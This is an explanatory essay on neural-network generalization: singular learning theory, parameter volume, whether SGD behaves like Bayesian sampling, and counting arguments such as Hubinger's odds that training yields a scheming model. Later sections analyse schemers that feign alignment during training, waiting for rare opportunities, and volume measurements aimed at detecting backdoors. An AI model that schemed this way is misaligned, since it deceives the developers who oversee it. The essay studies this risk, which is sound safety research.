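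For a neural network, the learner starts with equal probability for every setting in a bounded region of parameter space, and its prediction is an average over all of them. Pick any setting w* and any tolerance ε. After N predictions,

total error ≤ C + N·ε + total error of w*

where C = log₂(total volume / volume near w*). The volume near w* contains every setting whose predictions stay within ε of those of w* on all possible inputs, measured in bits.

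The learner's average over the whole space is at least as large as the contribution from the region near w*, which makes up a share 2⁻ᶜ of the space. On each prediction, every setting in that region gives the correct answer at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it. Multiplying these factors over N predictions and taking logarithms gives the bound. Any setting can serve as w*, so the tightest bound comes from the setting that best combines accuracy with a large volume around it.

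If the settings near w* make up 1/1,024 of the space, C is 10 bits. Over 1,000 predictions with a tolerance of 0.01, the learner loses at most 10 + 10 = 20 bits more than w* does, an average of 0.02 bits per prediction. C has the same role here as program length had for the first learner.

The main theorems of singular learning theory assume that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution, but Bushnaq's bound does not. If a learner trains on photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors, the same limit applies to its total error over both. In exchange, a setting counts as near w* only if it agrees with w* on every possible input, whereas V(ε) requires only a small average error on the training distribution. If w* gives exactly the correct probabilities, every setting that meets Bushnaq's condition also meets the condition for V(ε), so the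 volume is smaller or equal and the number of bits is at least as high. Restricting the possible inputs lowers the number of bits. For example, if an image classifier will never see pictures above a certain brightness, settings that differ only on such pictures count as near.

C can be large in practice. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for the language model Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, though this is only a rough guide because they used a different definition of closeness. With a C that large, the bound would be uninformative until the learner had made many millions of predictions.

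The bound also limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Giving a correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about ten bits of error, so a learner with a 20-bit limit could make two such mistakes, both on the first indoor photographs. And the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, which may not happen when a deployed AI system does something its developers never check.

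### Do networks behave like programs?

If the negative logarithm of a function's share of parameter space always matched the length of its shortest program, we could count programs instead of parameter settings, as Hubinger does. Bushnaq splits this assumption into two conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs does about as well as one using a neural network, apart from the extra program length needed to describe the network's architecture. He guesses that something like this is true, because a universal machine can simulate a network.

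The second conjecture is the reverse, that a network does about as well as a learner using programs. He thinks this is generally false because his bound counts anything that turns parameters into functions as a network, including a family of polynomials. He doubts that spreading probability evenly over a polynomial's parameter settings resembles spreading it over programs.

The conjecture might hold for networks that can simulate a universal machine, such as transformers that write out their reasoning step by step. Bushnaq tried to prove this and couldn't. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, he explains that the difficulty is letting unused parameters take any value. Suppose that each neuron stores one bit of the program and that a short program leaves some neurons unused. We can keep an unused neuron silent by making its bias very negative. Its weights can then take almost any value, as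 long as they aren't large enough to overwhelm the bias, but the bias has to stay very negative. If only a quarter of a neuron's settings keep it silent, leaving it unused shrinks the volume by a factor of four, as much as adding two bits to the program would. For 1,000 unused neurons, that is equivalent to 2,000 extra bits, whereas 1,000 unused bits in a computer's memory add nothing because they can take any value.

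Without a proof, we can't convert a difference in program length into a ratio of parameter volumes. If a schemer's goal takes 50 fewer bits to specify than another model's goal, the schemer would have 2⁵⁰ times the probability under the universal prior, but the ratio of their volumes in a transformer could be quite different.

### What the learning coefficient leaves out

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. The theory shows that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner puts most of its probability on parameter settings with low learning coefficients. The learner prefers simple functions only if low learning coefficients go with simplicity, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

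We can build a counterexample from the tanh network by adding a fixed curve h(x) to its output, which becomes h(x) + w1·tanh(w2·x). All the volumes stay the same, but the function with the lowest learning coefficient is now h, however complicated h is. The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used excludes this case, because describing the network now takes at least as many bits as describing h. So the learning coefficient measures how much parameter space a function takes up, but we still need facts about the architecture to know which functions take up the most.

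Murfet replied to Skalse in the comments that he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalize at all. He agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on real tasks, and Skalse said this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also distinguished description length, the information needed to specify a function from nothing, from the learning coefficient, which measures the information needed to improve a setting that is already almost right.

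Murfet and Skalse still disagreed about what to study next. Murfet thinks it is progress to reduce generalization to a few measurable quantities, including λ. Skalse prefers to study the parameter-function map directly. He argues that if simple functions have exponentially more settings, and training roughly samples from the settings that fit, then generalization follows without the rest of the theory. The random-sampling experiments support the first premise. Skalse also expects low learning coefficients to go with simplicity in neural networks, but this has not been proved.

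Another commenter objected that description length has little relevance to neural networks, because training searches through parameters, not short programs. Skalse answered that there must be some connection, because people judge whether a network has generalized well by their own expectations, which mostly favour computationally simple explanations.

### Simple for a transformer

Skalse also points out that researchers don't know exactly which kind of complexity networks avoid, and that different architectures probably avoid different kinds. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are a clear example. PARITY, FIRST and MAJORITY are three functions of a string of 0s and 1s. PARITY checks whether the number of 1s is even, FIRST returns the first digit, and MAJORITY checks whether there are more 1s than 0s. Each can be computed by a very short program. The program for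 PARITY needs to remember only one bit, which it flips whenever it reads a 1.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied how much parameter space such functions occupy in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They used a string's sensitivity, the number of digits that would each change the output if flipped alone. In PARITY, flipping any digit changes the output, so a string of 100 digits has a sensitivity of 100. In FIRST, every string has a sensitivity of 1. In MAJORITY, most strings have a sensitivity of 0, because one flip can change the output only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

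A transformer with random parameters provably has, with probability 1, many strings of sensitivity 0 once the strings are long enough, meaning that flipping any one digit leaves the output unchanged. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings. For long strings, the settings that compute these functions therefore have zero volume, even though their programs are tiny. This is roughly because a transformer averages over all the digits in its input. In a string of N digits, one flip changes the average by about 1/N, which becomes negligible as N grows. The network can amplify the change through layer normalization, which divides by a measure of how much the numbers inside the network vary. A tiny change becomes a large one if that measure is almost 0, but only a small volume of settings brings it close enough.

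This isn't just because there are more functions with low sensitivity. A function drawn at random from all functions on long strings has at least one string of sensitivity 0 only about 63% of the time.

The theorem doesn't determine what happens with strings of ordinary length. For a transformer with 6 layers and 512 numbers for each position in the string, it gives a lower bound of N^37.6 strings of sensitivity 0. At N = 100 that is about 10⁷⁵ strings, but only about 10³⁰ binary strings of that length exist, so the theorem can't apply there. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on strings of moderate length, the networks learned FIRST and MAJORITY reliably but failed on PARITY. They conjecture that MAJORITY occupies a positive volume.

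An earlier paper, *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024), gives a related result about the neighbourhood of a single parameter setting. A transformer can compute a highly sensitive function, but when the inputs are long, a small change to its parameters usually produces a much less sensitive one.

Developers can change what counts as simple for a network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes evidence that the choice of activation function, the formula a neuron applies to its sum, changes the strength of the bias. It also describes an automatic search for activation functions that suit particular tasks. The simplicity bias makes it hard for some networks to represent sharp edges in images, and it encourages shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happens to work in training. The agent that ran to the right instead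 of toward the coin had learned a shortcut of this kind, a simple rule that was wrong.

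## Does gradient descent find functions in proportion to their volume?

Simple functions take up more of parameter space, but this predicts the result of training only if gradient descent finds each function about as often as choosing parameters at random would.

### Training and guessing

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, turned this condition into a hypothesis they could test. Suppose we draw parameters from the initialization distribution over and over, and keep only the networks that make no errors on a training set S. If a function f fits S, its probability among the networks we keep is

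P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the volume of f and P(S) is the combined volume of all the functions that fit. The B stands for Bayesian, because Bayes' rule gives this answer to someone who starts with the volumes as probabilities and then sees S. Now suppose that we draw parameters once, train with SGD until the network makes no errors on S, and write down which function we got. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that we get f this way. The sampling hypothesis is that

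P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S)

We can check this by hand for the payment unit with 27 settings. Guessing gives "always 0" a probability of 12/15. To train the unit instead, we can use the perceptron rule, a simple relative of gradient descent. We show the unit its two examples in turn. Whenever it outputs 1 instead of 0, we subtract 1 from b and from the weight of every input that was 1. From the setting (1, 1, 1), for instance, the unit wrongly outputs 1 at (0,0), so b falls to 0. It then wrongly outputs 1 at (1,0), so w1 falls to 0 and b to −1. The unit now fits both examples and computes "always 0". Starting once from each of the 27 settings gives these results:

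| Function that fits | Guessing | Training, (0,0) shown first | Training, (1,0) shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12/15 (80%) | 22/27 (81%) | 21/27 (78%) |
| x2 | 1/15 (7%) | 2/27 (7%) | 2/27 (7%) |
| x2 and not x1 | 1/15 (7%) | 2/27 (7%) | 3/27 (11%) |
| AND | 1/15 (7%) | 1/27 (4%) | 1/27 (4%) |

Volume predicts the most common function well. But AND turns up only about half as often as its volume predicts, because training reaches it only when the unit starts at the one setting that computes AND. Showing the example (1,0) first also makes "x2 and not x1", which pays out on approvals that nobody requested, 50% more likely.

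### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues ran the same comparison on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to label each digit as even or odd. They identified each function by its labels on 100 other images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the network a million times from different random starts and counted how often each function appeared.

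Nobody could guess parameters at random until a network classified 10,000 images correctly, so the guessing side of the comparison used a million samples from the wide-network approximation that Valle Pérez and colleagues had used.

The two counts agreed closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the results of both methods. The average function had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, but for the common ones the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. On average, training misclassified 1.88% of the 100 images and guessing misclassified 1.61%. The two probabilities were also correlated in similar experiments with photographs of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and in runs with four variants of SGD.

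A factor of ten is small compared with thirty orders of magnitude, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether training has a 2% or a 20% chance of finding a bad function.

The differences between the methods also changed with the details of training. With the training method Adam, the average error was 1.13% when each step used a batch of 32 images and 2.67% when it used 512. Making the steps four times as large lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. The volumes were the same in all these runs, so they can't explain why the error more than doubled with the larger batch. With a different formula for the training error, larger batches lowered the error.

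The match became much worse when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The error rate on the test images was then 13.4% for training, compared with 5.8% for guessing. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the guesses but only 24.3% of the training runs. The other training runs found functions that never appeared among the guesses.

Mingard and colleagues think that volume explains why networks generalize at all, and that changing the batch size, step size or optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) can make them generalize a little better.

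Their test was limited because two networks that agree on 100 images may disagree on many others. The approximation also assumes very wide networks, where the hypothesis is most likely to be true. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) concludes that optimizers approximate Bayesian sampling in wide networks, and explores how this breaks down when networks learn features, meaning internal representations suited to the task. One section title in the thesis repeats the earlier paper's question and adds the answer "Depends on the neural network".

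### Why training might follow volume

Mingard and colleagues offer an informal explanation for why gradient descent, surprisingly, behaves somewhat like drawing parameter settings at random. Every function has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. If one function takes up 10²⁰ times as much parameter space as another, its basin is probably larger too, whatever route training takes. If two functions have similar volumes, the details of the route can affect which one training finds. This would explain why the match got worse with random labels, which made the differences in volume smaller.

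They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, whose shapes depend on their sequences. Evolution doesn't draw sequences at random, but it tends to reach shapes roughly in proportion to the number of sequences that produce them.

An older argument, from physics, treats the random batches in SGD as noise that perturbs the parameters. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) shows that SGD would follow the same equation as a known method of Bayesian sampling if this noise were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. Real SGD noise is stronger in steep directions, and the sampling method needs a very long time to reach the Bayesian distribution.

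Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian distribution. For example, in a valley that is four times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, the region with error below any given tolerance is twice as long in the gentle direction. But gradient descent shrinks the distance to the bottom by a factor of e^(−t) in the gentle direction and e^(−4t) in the steep one, where t is the training time. At t = 3, networks that started evenly spread around the bottom are about 8,000 times as spread out in the gentle direction as in the steep one, rather than twice.

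They endorse a weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, training may favour some points within a low-error region, but the chance of ending up in each region is proportional to the region's volume. This is enough to predict behaviour if all the networks within a region behave alike.

### Guessing until a network fits

With very few training examples, researchers can sample networks at random until one fits, without using the approximation. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk about their 2023 paper, Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis based on such tests. They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters, to tell two classes of image apart, with between 2 and 32 training images. They drew each parameter uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network labelled every training image correctly.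 Labelling 32 images correctly by flipping coins would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average.

The guessed networks could have been useless, since this network can fit all the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Instead they generalized about as well as networks that SGD had trained to a similar loss. (The loss is the error score that training reduces, and it keeps falling after a network gets every label right, as the network becomes more confident.)

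Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses. Before measuring the loss, they rescaled the weights in each layer, because scaling up the weights of a correct network lowers its loss without changing any label. Without the restriction to similar losses, SGD did much better than guessing, because most guessed networks had a higher loss. So even this experiment showed that, among networks that fit the training images, SGD tends to find those with a low loss.

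*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) concludes that the tendency to generalize doesn't depend strongly on the optimizer. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced guessing with searches that change one parameter at a time or look near the best setting so far. The resulting networks generalized similarly to those trained with SGD, but the paper acknowledges that these searches don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

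Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the similarity between SGD and guessing depended on a poor choice of starting weights. They obtained 2,000 LeNets by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. Weights that large make a network's outputs huge, so its loss almost vanishes once it labels the training images correctly, and SGD practically stops. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. Smaller weights didn't improve guessing, because shrinking all the weights in a layer of this network doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

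SGD made more than four times as many errors with one choice of starting weights as with the other, even though both choices give every labelling of the images the same volume. This is strong evidence against the sampling hypothesis for small training sets.

Peleg and Hein also changed the network's size. Widening it helped SGD but made little difference to guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made both methods worse, so they attribute that effect to the architecture.

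### Does the gap close with more data?

Experiments with more training data had given contrary evidence. Pakman and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2026) used techniques from molecular physics to estimate how many low-error settings reach each level of performance on new data. In many of their models, most of these settings did at least as well as those found by highly tuned SGD. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the number of training examples explained the disagreement, so they tested training sets of intermediate size.

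They used the networks with weights of +1 or −1, so they could estimate how many settings get a given number of training and test images right. They ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and is less likely to move to a pair of scores the more settings they estimated for that pair. Each time the walk visited a pair, they raised its estimate. Once the walk visited all the pairs about equally often, the estimates were close to the real proportions. The longest run took 645 hours (about 27 days).

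The table gives their results for the smallest network, which classified images into ten classes. "Random" is the most common accuracy on new images among the settings that fit every training image. "Trained" is the average accuracy after gradient descent on the whole training set.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
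| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent was ahead by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 training images and by 5 to 14 points with 600, across all three networks and both sets of images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

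Part of this narrowing comes from measuring the gap in percentage points, which must shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. We can instead compare the number of errors. On the digits, the random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6. By this measure, the two methods became less alike on the digits and more alike on the clothing.

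The results of Yang and colleagues and of Mingard and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap could close with thousands of images. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, training and guessing matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. But Pakman and colleagues stopped at 600 images, and they caution that networks with only two possible values per weight differ from typical ones.

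### Why random networks generalize at all

Even where random drawing does worse than SGD, it does far better than chance, which is 10% on these ten-class tasks. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that we should expect this when a small network, the "teacher", could have produced all the correct labels. The reason is that a larger network can have parameters that don't affect its output, like spare bits in a computer's memory.

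For example, take a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, whose weights can each take 256 values (8 bits). It has 1,100 weights, or 8,800 bits. Suppose a teacher network with two hidden neurons produces the correct labels. The large network computes the same function if two of its neurons copy the teacher's and the other 98 have outgoing weights of 0. This fixes 120 weights, or 960 bits. The remaining 980 weights can have any value because they don't affect the output. A random setting of the weights therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least 2⁻⁹⁶⁰.

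So if we guess until a network fits, we will try about 2⁹⁶⁰ networks at most, on average. A network that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs has less than a 0.95ᴺ chance of fitting N random examples. With 13,600 examples this is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁶, so it is very unlikely that any of the 2⁹⁶⁰ networks is that bad and still fits. Buzaglo and colleagues' exact theorem allows for luck in the number of guesses. It guarantees an error below 5% with 99% probability once N exceeds

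(ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/0.01)) / 0.05

where p is the probability of drawing the teacher's function, and this also comes to about 13,600. A standard bound that treats all the settings of the large network alike would require about 122,000 examples.

The proof relies on weights that can be exactly 0. If weights can take any value in a range, the settings that copy the teacher exactly have no volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to such networks by counting settings that nearly copy the teacher. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error of at most roughly

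w·d·W·D / n

after n examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. For w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 100,000, while the large network has about nine million weights.

Madhow and Wang also let an adversary change some of the training labels. A random network that fits the altered labels still labels most new inputs correctly, if few enough labels were changed. This is consistent with the experiment in which a fifth of the labels were random and networks found by guessing made fewer errors than trained ones.

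These theorems are about networks drawn at random, so they don't establish what SGD will do. They do show that a network can generalize without help from the optimizer. The guarantees cover new inputs from the same source as the training data, so a schemer that waits for a rare opportunity could satisfy them.

### Networks trained to fail

The volume hypothesis also predicts that networks which fit the training data but fail on new inputs occupy little volume. To study such networks, researchers have to make them on purpose. For *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang and colleagues trained a network to do well on the normal training data and badly on a set of extra examples, called a poison set.

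Huang and colleagues also trained one image network with 13 optimizers, two of which didn't use gradients. All 13 trained networks generalized far better than a linear model, and they concluded that the shape of the loss over parameter space mattered more than the optimizer. They proposed that bad solutions are rare because these solutions occupy small regions, and their measurements on small networks were consistent with this.

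Scherlis and Belrose improved the measurement method. They estimate the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained network in which the network's predictions change by less than about 0.014 bits on average. They move away from the network in a random direction until the predictions change by more than that, and record the distance r. With n parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

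The simplest estimates come out far too small because the distance to the edge is raised to the power of the number of parameters. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, a direction in which the edge is 1% farther away counts about 10^14,700 times as much. A hundred random directions will almost certainly miss the ones that contribute most of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose look for those directions using the record of past gradients that the optimizer Adam keeps. Their estimates are very unlikely to be much too large, so when two estimates disagree, they trust the larger one. They don't know how close even their best estimates are to the true volume.

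They then poisoned a 3.4-million-parameter image network. Early in training it occupied a larger region than an ordinary copy, because the poison slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps it began to overfit, and its region became smaller than the ordinary copy's. They could detect the difference using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope such measurements will eventually help find backdoors or scheming in models.

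There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, it covers only the region around each network, as does the estimate for Pythia 31M. Fan, Sandlund and Ko point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) that solutions which generalize well could each have a small region and still dominate the total volume if there are enough of them. Second, the poisoned network shows that training can find a small region when the loss rewards it. Volume can only make a difference between networks that the training process treats alike, so a developer who accidentally rewards bad behaviour can't rely on that behaviour's small volume to keep training from finding it.

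Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume of the region around the language model Pythia 31M at several points in its training. The volume shrank rapidly at first and then smoothly as the model learned more. They had no poisoned language model to compare it with, and they say that more research is needed to confirm or refute any specific version of the volume hypothesis.

### Starting from a pretrained model

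The image networks in these comparisons and Pythia 31M all started training with random parameters. But chatbot developers usually give a model general training on text, called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions or earn rewards.

This changes the hypothesis itself, because P_SGD averages over random starting points, while further training begins from a single point. Suppose earlier training left the payment unit at (0, 1, 0), where it computes "x2". The unit already fits both examples, so more training on them changes nothing. We get "x2" every time, although only 1/15 of the settings that fit the examples compute it.

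Treating pretraining and further training as one long run usually doesn't save the hypothesis. The hypothesis would then predict a random draw from the settings that fit both sets of data, but developers usually don't keep showing the model its pretraining data, so nothing ensures that the final model still fits it. The outcome depends on which functions training can reach from the pretrained parameters, and a function with an enormous total volume may have very little of it nearby.

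The language-model copies reacted differently to the same further training on insecure code, so their starting points mattered. A calculation based only on the initialization distribution and that further training would have made the same prediction for every copy.

The networks that Mingard and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues, Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues compared with random draws were also tiny by current standards, and none were transformers. So we can't infer from their results how closely even the pretraining of a frontier model follows volume.

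Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct measurement, the volume of the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would be almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. When a single pretrained model is trained further, there is only one starting point, so the probability depends on the order of the examples and other random choices during training.

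## From the volume of functions to the likelihood of goals

Suppose training finds each function about as often as its volume predicts, though the evidence for this is mixed. We would still have to get from functions to goals, because models with the same goal can compute different functions. For example, two models that both want to follow their developers' instructions may phrase their answers differently or make different arithmetic mistakes. Under this assumption, the probability that training produces a goal is roughly the sum of the volumes of all the functions that a model with that goal might compute.

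In the payment unit, the two functions that release money on an approval nobody requested have one setting each, while "always 0" has 12. If the unit could compute 13 functions with that fault, each with one setting, the fault would be more likely than "always 0". The worry about schemers is similar. The intended goal may have more volume than any single schemer's goal, but there are a great many goals a schemer could have, and their volumes add up.

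### The odds in bits

Nobody can measure these volumes, so Hubinger compares description lengths instead. If volume halves with each extra bit of description, as it does for programs, a model that takes n bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

Since Hubinger assumes that aligned models and schemers differ only in their goals, the lengths of their world models and planning procedures cancel when we compare the two. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and let s be the number of extra bits for the reasoning that makes a schemer act aligned. The aligned model then has weight 2^(−g), and a schemer whose goal takes k bits has weight 2^(−k−s).

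We can describe goals the way we described programs, so that no complete description is the beginning of another. The goals' own weights, 2^(−k), then sum to at most 1. Let q be the total weight of the goals that motivate scheming. For example, if there were only four possible goals, with descriptions of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If every goal except the shortest motivated scheming, q would be 1/2.

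All the schemers together have a weight of q·2^(−s). Dividing by the aligned model's weight gives

odds of schemer to aligned ≈ q·2^(g−s)

The odds are very sensitive to g and s:

| Intended goal (g) | Extra reasoning (s) | Share of goals that motivate scheming (q) | Odds of schemer to aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 20 bits | 1/2 | 512 to 1 |
| 10 bits | 20 bits | 1/2 | 1 to 2,048 |
| 30 bits | 40 bits | 1/2 | 1 to 2,048 |
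| 30 bits | 20 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 to 1 |

The number of goals doesn't appear in the formula. Splitting a goal with a weight of 1/4, such as "collect gold", into two goals with weights of 1/8, such as "collect gold by mining" and "collect gold by trading", gives us more goals but the same q. Since q can't exceed 1, the variety of schemers' goals can save them at most the g bits needed to specify a particular goal, and they need s bits to get that saving.

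The odds are usually extreme in one direction or the other, so our uncertainty about g and s matters more than the odds for any particular values. Suppose we think g is equally likely to be 30 or 10, with s = 20 and q = 1/2. The probability of a schemer is 99.8% if g is 30 and 0.05% if g is 10, which averages to about 50%. If someone accepts the formula and gives a moderate probability of scheming, that probability mostly reflects how likely they think it is that g is larger than s.

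Real networks may violate the formula's assumptions. The two kinds of model may need different world models. The goal may not be a separate part of the model, as Belrose and Pope argue. Bushnaq couldn't prove that volume halves with each extra bit in transformers, so that assumption may fail too. The formula also assumes that every schemer plays along perfectly in training and needs the same s bits of reasoning whatever its goal.

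If we got g and s by taking logarithms of volumes, the formula would be true by definition and couldn't predict anything. Belrose and Pope point out that if we choose a code that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, and call whatever is short in that code "simple", then "simple" just means "likely". Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". If each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more suspects fit it. To avoid this, we need a separate way to estimate g and s. Hubinger uses the length of the code that would express the model's algorithm, and Carlsmith prefers the number of parameters the network uses for it.

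### Greenblatt's restatement

Hubinger published a similar calculation in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He supposed that the simplest aligned goal takes a bits, and that a deceptive goal takes l bits to make it long-term and b more bits to fill in everything else. He argued that a deceptive goal is more likely than an aligned one if l is less than a, even when l + b is greater than a, meaning that the simplest complete deceptive goal is longer than the aligned one.

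The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the role of b confusing and offered a restatement, which Hubinger endorsed. In Greenblatt's version, l is the number of bits needed to narrow the space of goals to the long-term ones, and b is the number of further bits needed to pick out the simplest of those. The condition l < a then means that the long-term goals together have more total weight than the simplest aligned goal. This is the formula above with g = a, q = 2^(−l) and s = 0.

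Suppose a is 30, l is 5 and b is 40. The simplest schemer's goal takes 45 bits, so the aligned goal outweighs it by 2¹⁵, or 32,768 to 1. But the long-term goals together have a weight of 1/32, which is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times that of the aligned goal. Comparing only the simplest member of each class, as Hubinger did in his talk, would favor the wrong class here.

The example works only if there are enough goals. If the simplest one has a weight of 2^(−45), it takes at least 2⁴⁰ goals, about a trillion, to reach a combined weight of 1/32. Most of the weight must therefore be spread over that many goals of about equal complexity, and a model with any of them must be able to scheme with no extra code.

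Another comment challenged Hubinger's assumption that only one goal gets high reward without scheming. A model's world model may contain many things that correlate almost perfectly with reward, and the weights of the corresponding goals add up too. Suppose that 1,024 goals, including the intended one, get high reward without scheming and take 30 bits each. With s = 20 and q = 1/2, the odds of schemers to non-schemers fall from 512:1 to 1:2. The chance of getting exactly the intended goal doesn't improve, at 1 in 1,536. But the comment argued that many of the other 1,023 goals could be safe enough in practice, for example because the model cares only about the near future. Hubinger agreed that he had made the assumption, and defended the simple model as a way to avoid confused reasoning.

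### What it costs to specify the intended goal

In Hubinger's account, g grows with the complexity of what the developers want, while a schemer's goal can stay as simple as "gold coins". So he expects training to favor schemers once the training objective is complicated enough. He is less worried about models trained only to predict text, since "predict the next word" is a simple goal. He estimated a 30% chance of deceptively aligned models if such training is the first route to transformative AI, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning.

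A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post thought this contrast was mistaken, because what matters is how simple a goal is for a model that already understands the world. For such a model, a close stand-in for reward might be just as simple as text prediction. Otherwise, the commenter argued, developers could make deception considerably less likely by replacing their messy process for choosing training text with a tidy rule, such as "every page that a Reddit post with more than three upvotes links to", and that seems very implausible.

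The researcher Robert Kirk made a more general objection in the comments on Hubinger's talk. To play along, a schemer has to represent the training objective in its world model, along with something that picks the objective out, so that it can plan to do well on it. If this makes its world model longer than an aligned model's, the extra length counts against the schemer. If the world models are the same, the aligned model's goal can simply refer to the objective already represented there. The intended goal would then add only the length of a reference, and a reference to the developers' wishes needn't be any longer than a reference to gold.

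Hubinger repeated his point that a schemer works this out while it runs. Kirk replied that an aligned model could do the same, with a goal such as "do what the training process rewards". But after talking to Hubinger, Kirk accepted his position for the case where only simplicity matters. The simplest world model might then be little more than the laws of physics, and the model would work out everything else as it runs. A goal written in terms of physics would have to spell out what the developers want, while a model with an arbitrary simple goal would find this out for itself because it needs to know.

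Kirk's concession applies to an idealized learner with practically unlimited time to think. No real network could derive its developers' wishes from physics every time it answers a question. Large language models also seem to store many human concepts in their weights, as Carlsmith says of GPT-4, and developers usually pretrain a model on human text before they train it to pursue anything. Kirk's original objection is much stronger for such a model, because the model already has the concepts it would need to refer to.

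A reference can still be hard to get right. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is a simple way to find its mother but fails if a person raises the duckling. Similarly, a model might learn to do whatever a certain computer records, whatever the person in a certain chair wants, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, wants. Each of these usually matches the developers' wishes, and the developers would have to find the cases where it doesn't. The difficulty of getting the right reference therefore includes whatever it takes to rule out these simple substitutes.

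### How big is the saving?

Carlsmith doubts that schemers save many parameters. He first estimates the most that a model could use to store a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts like this, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million parameters at most. A schemer that left honesty out of its goal would save no more than a millionth of the model's parameters. The schemer also has to understand honesty if its developers reward it, so it would save only the extra parameters needed to make a known concept into a goal.

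To estimate how many extra parameters that takes, he imagines that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list. "Pleasure" might be number 15, and the Japanese aesthetic idea of "wabi-sabi" number 125,355, which takes a few more bits to write down. Even if the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), an efficient numbering would need at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, an aligned goal whose concept has a number of average length needs at most 50 more parameters than the simplest schemer's goal, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

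Whether 50 bits is small depends on why simplicity matters. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work, which raises reward. On that view, 50 parameters out of a trillion make practically no difference. But if training finds functions in proportion to their volume, 50 bits multiply the odds by 2⁵⁰, however large the rest of the model is. The true figure could also be higher than 50 bits. In the earlier table of shares, holding a single weight to the tightest tolerance ruled out 99.9% of its range, which takes about ten bits. At that rate, 50 parameters would take 500 bits, though the parameters a schemer needs for its extra reasoning would take more bits too.

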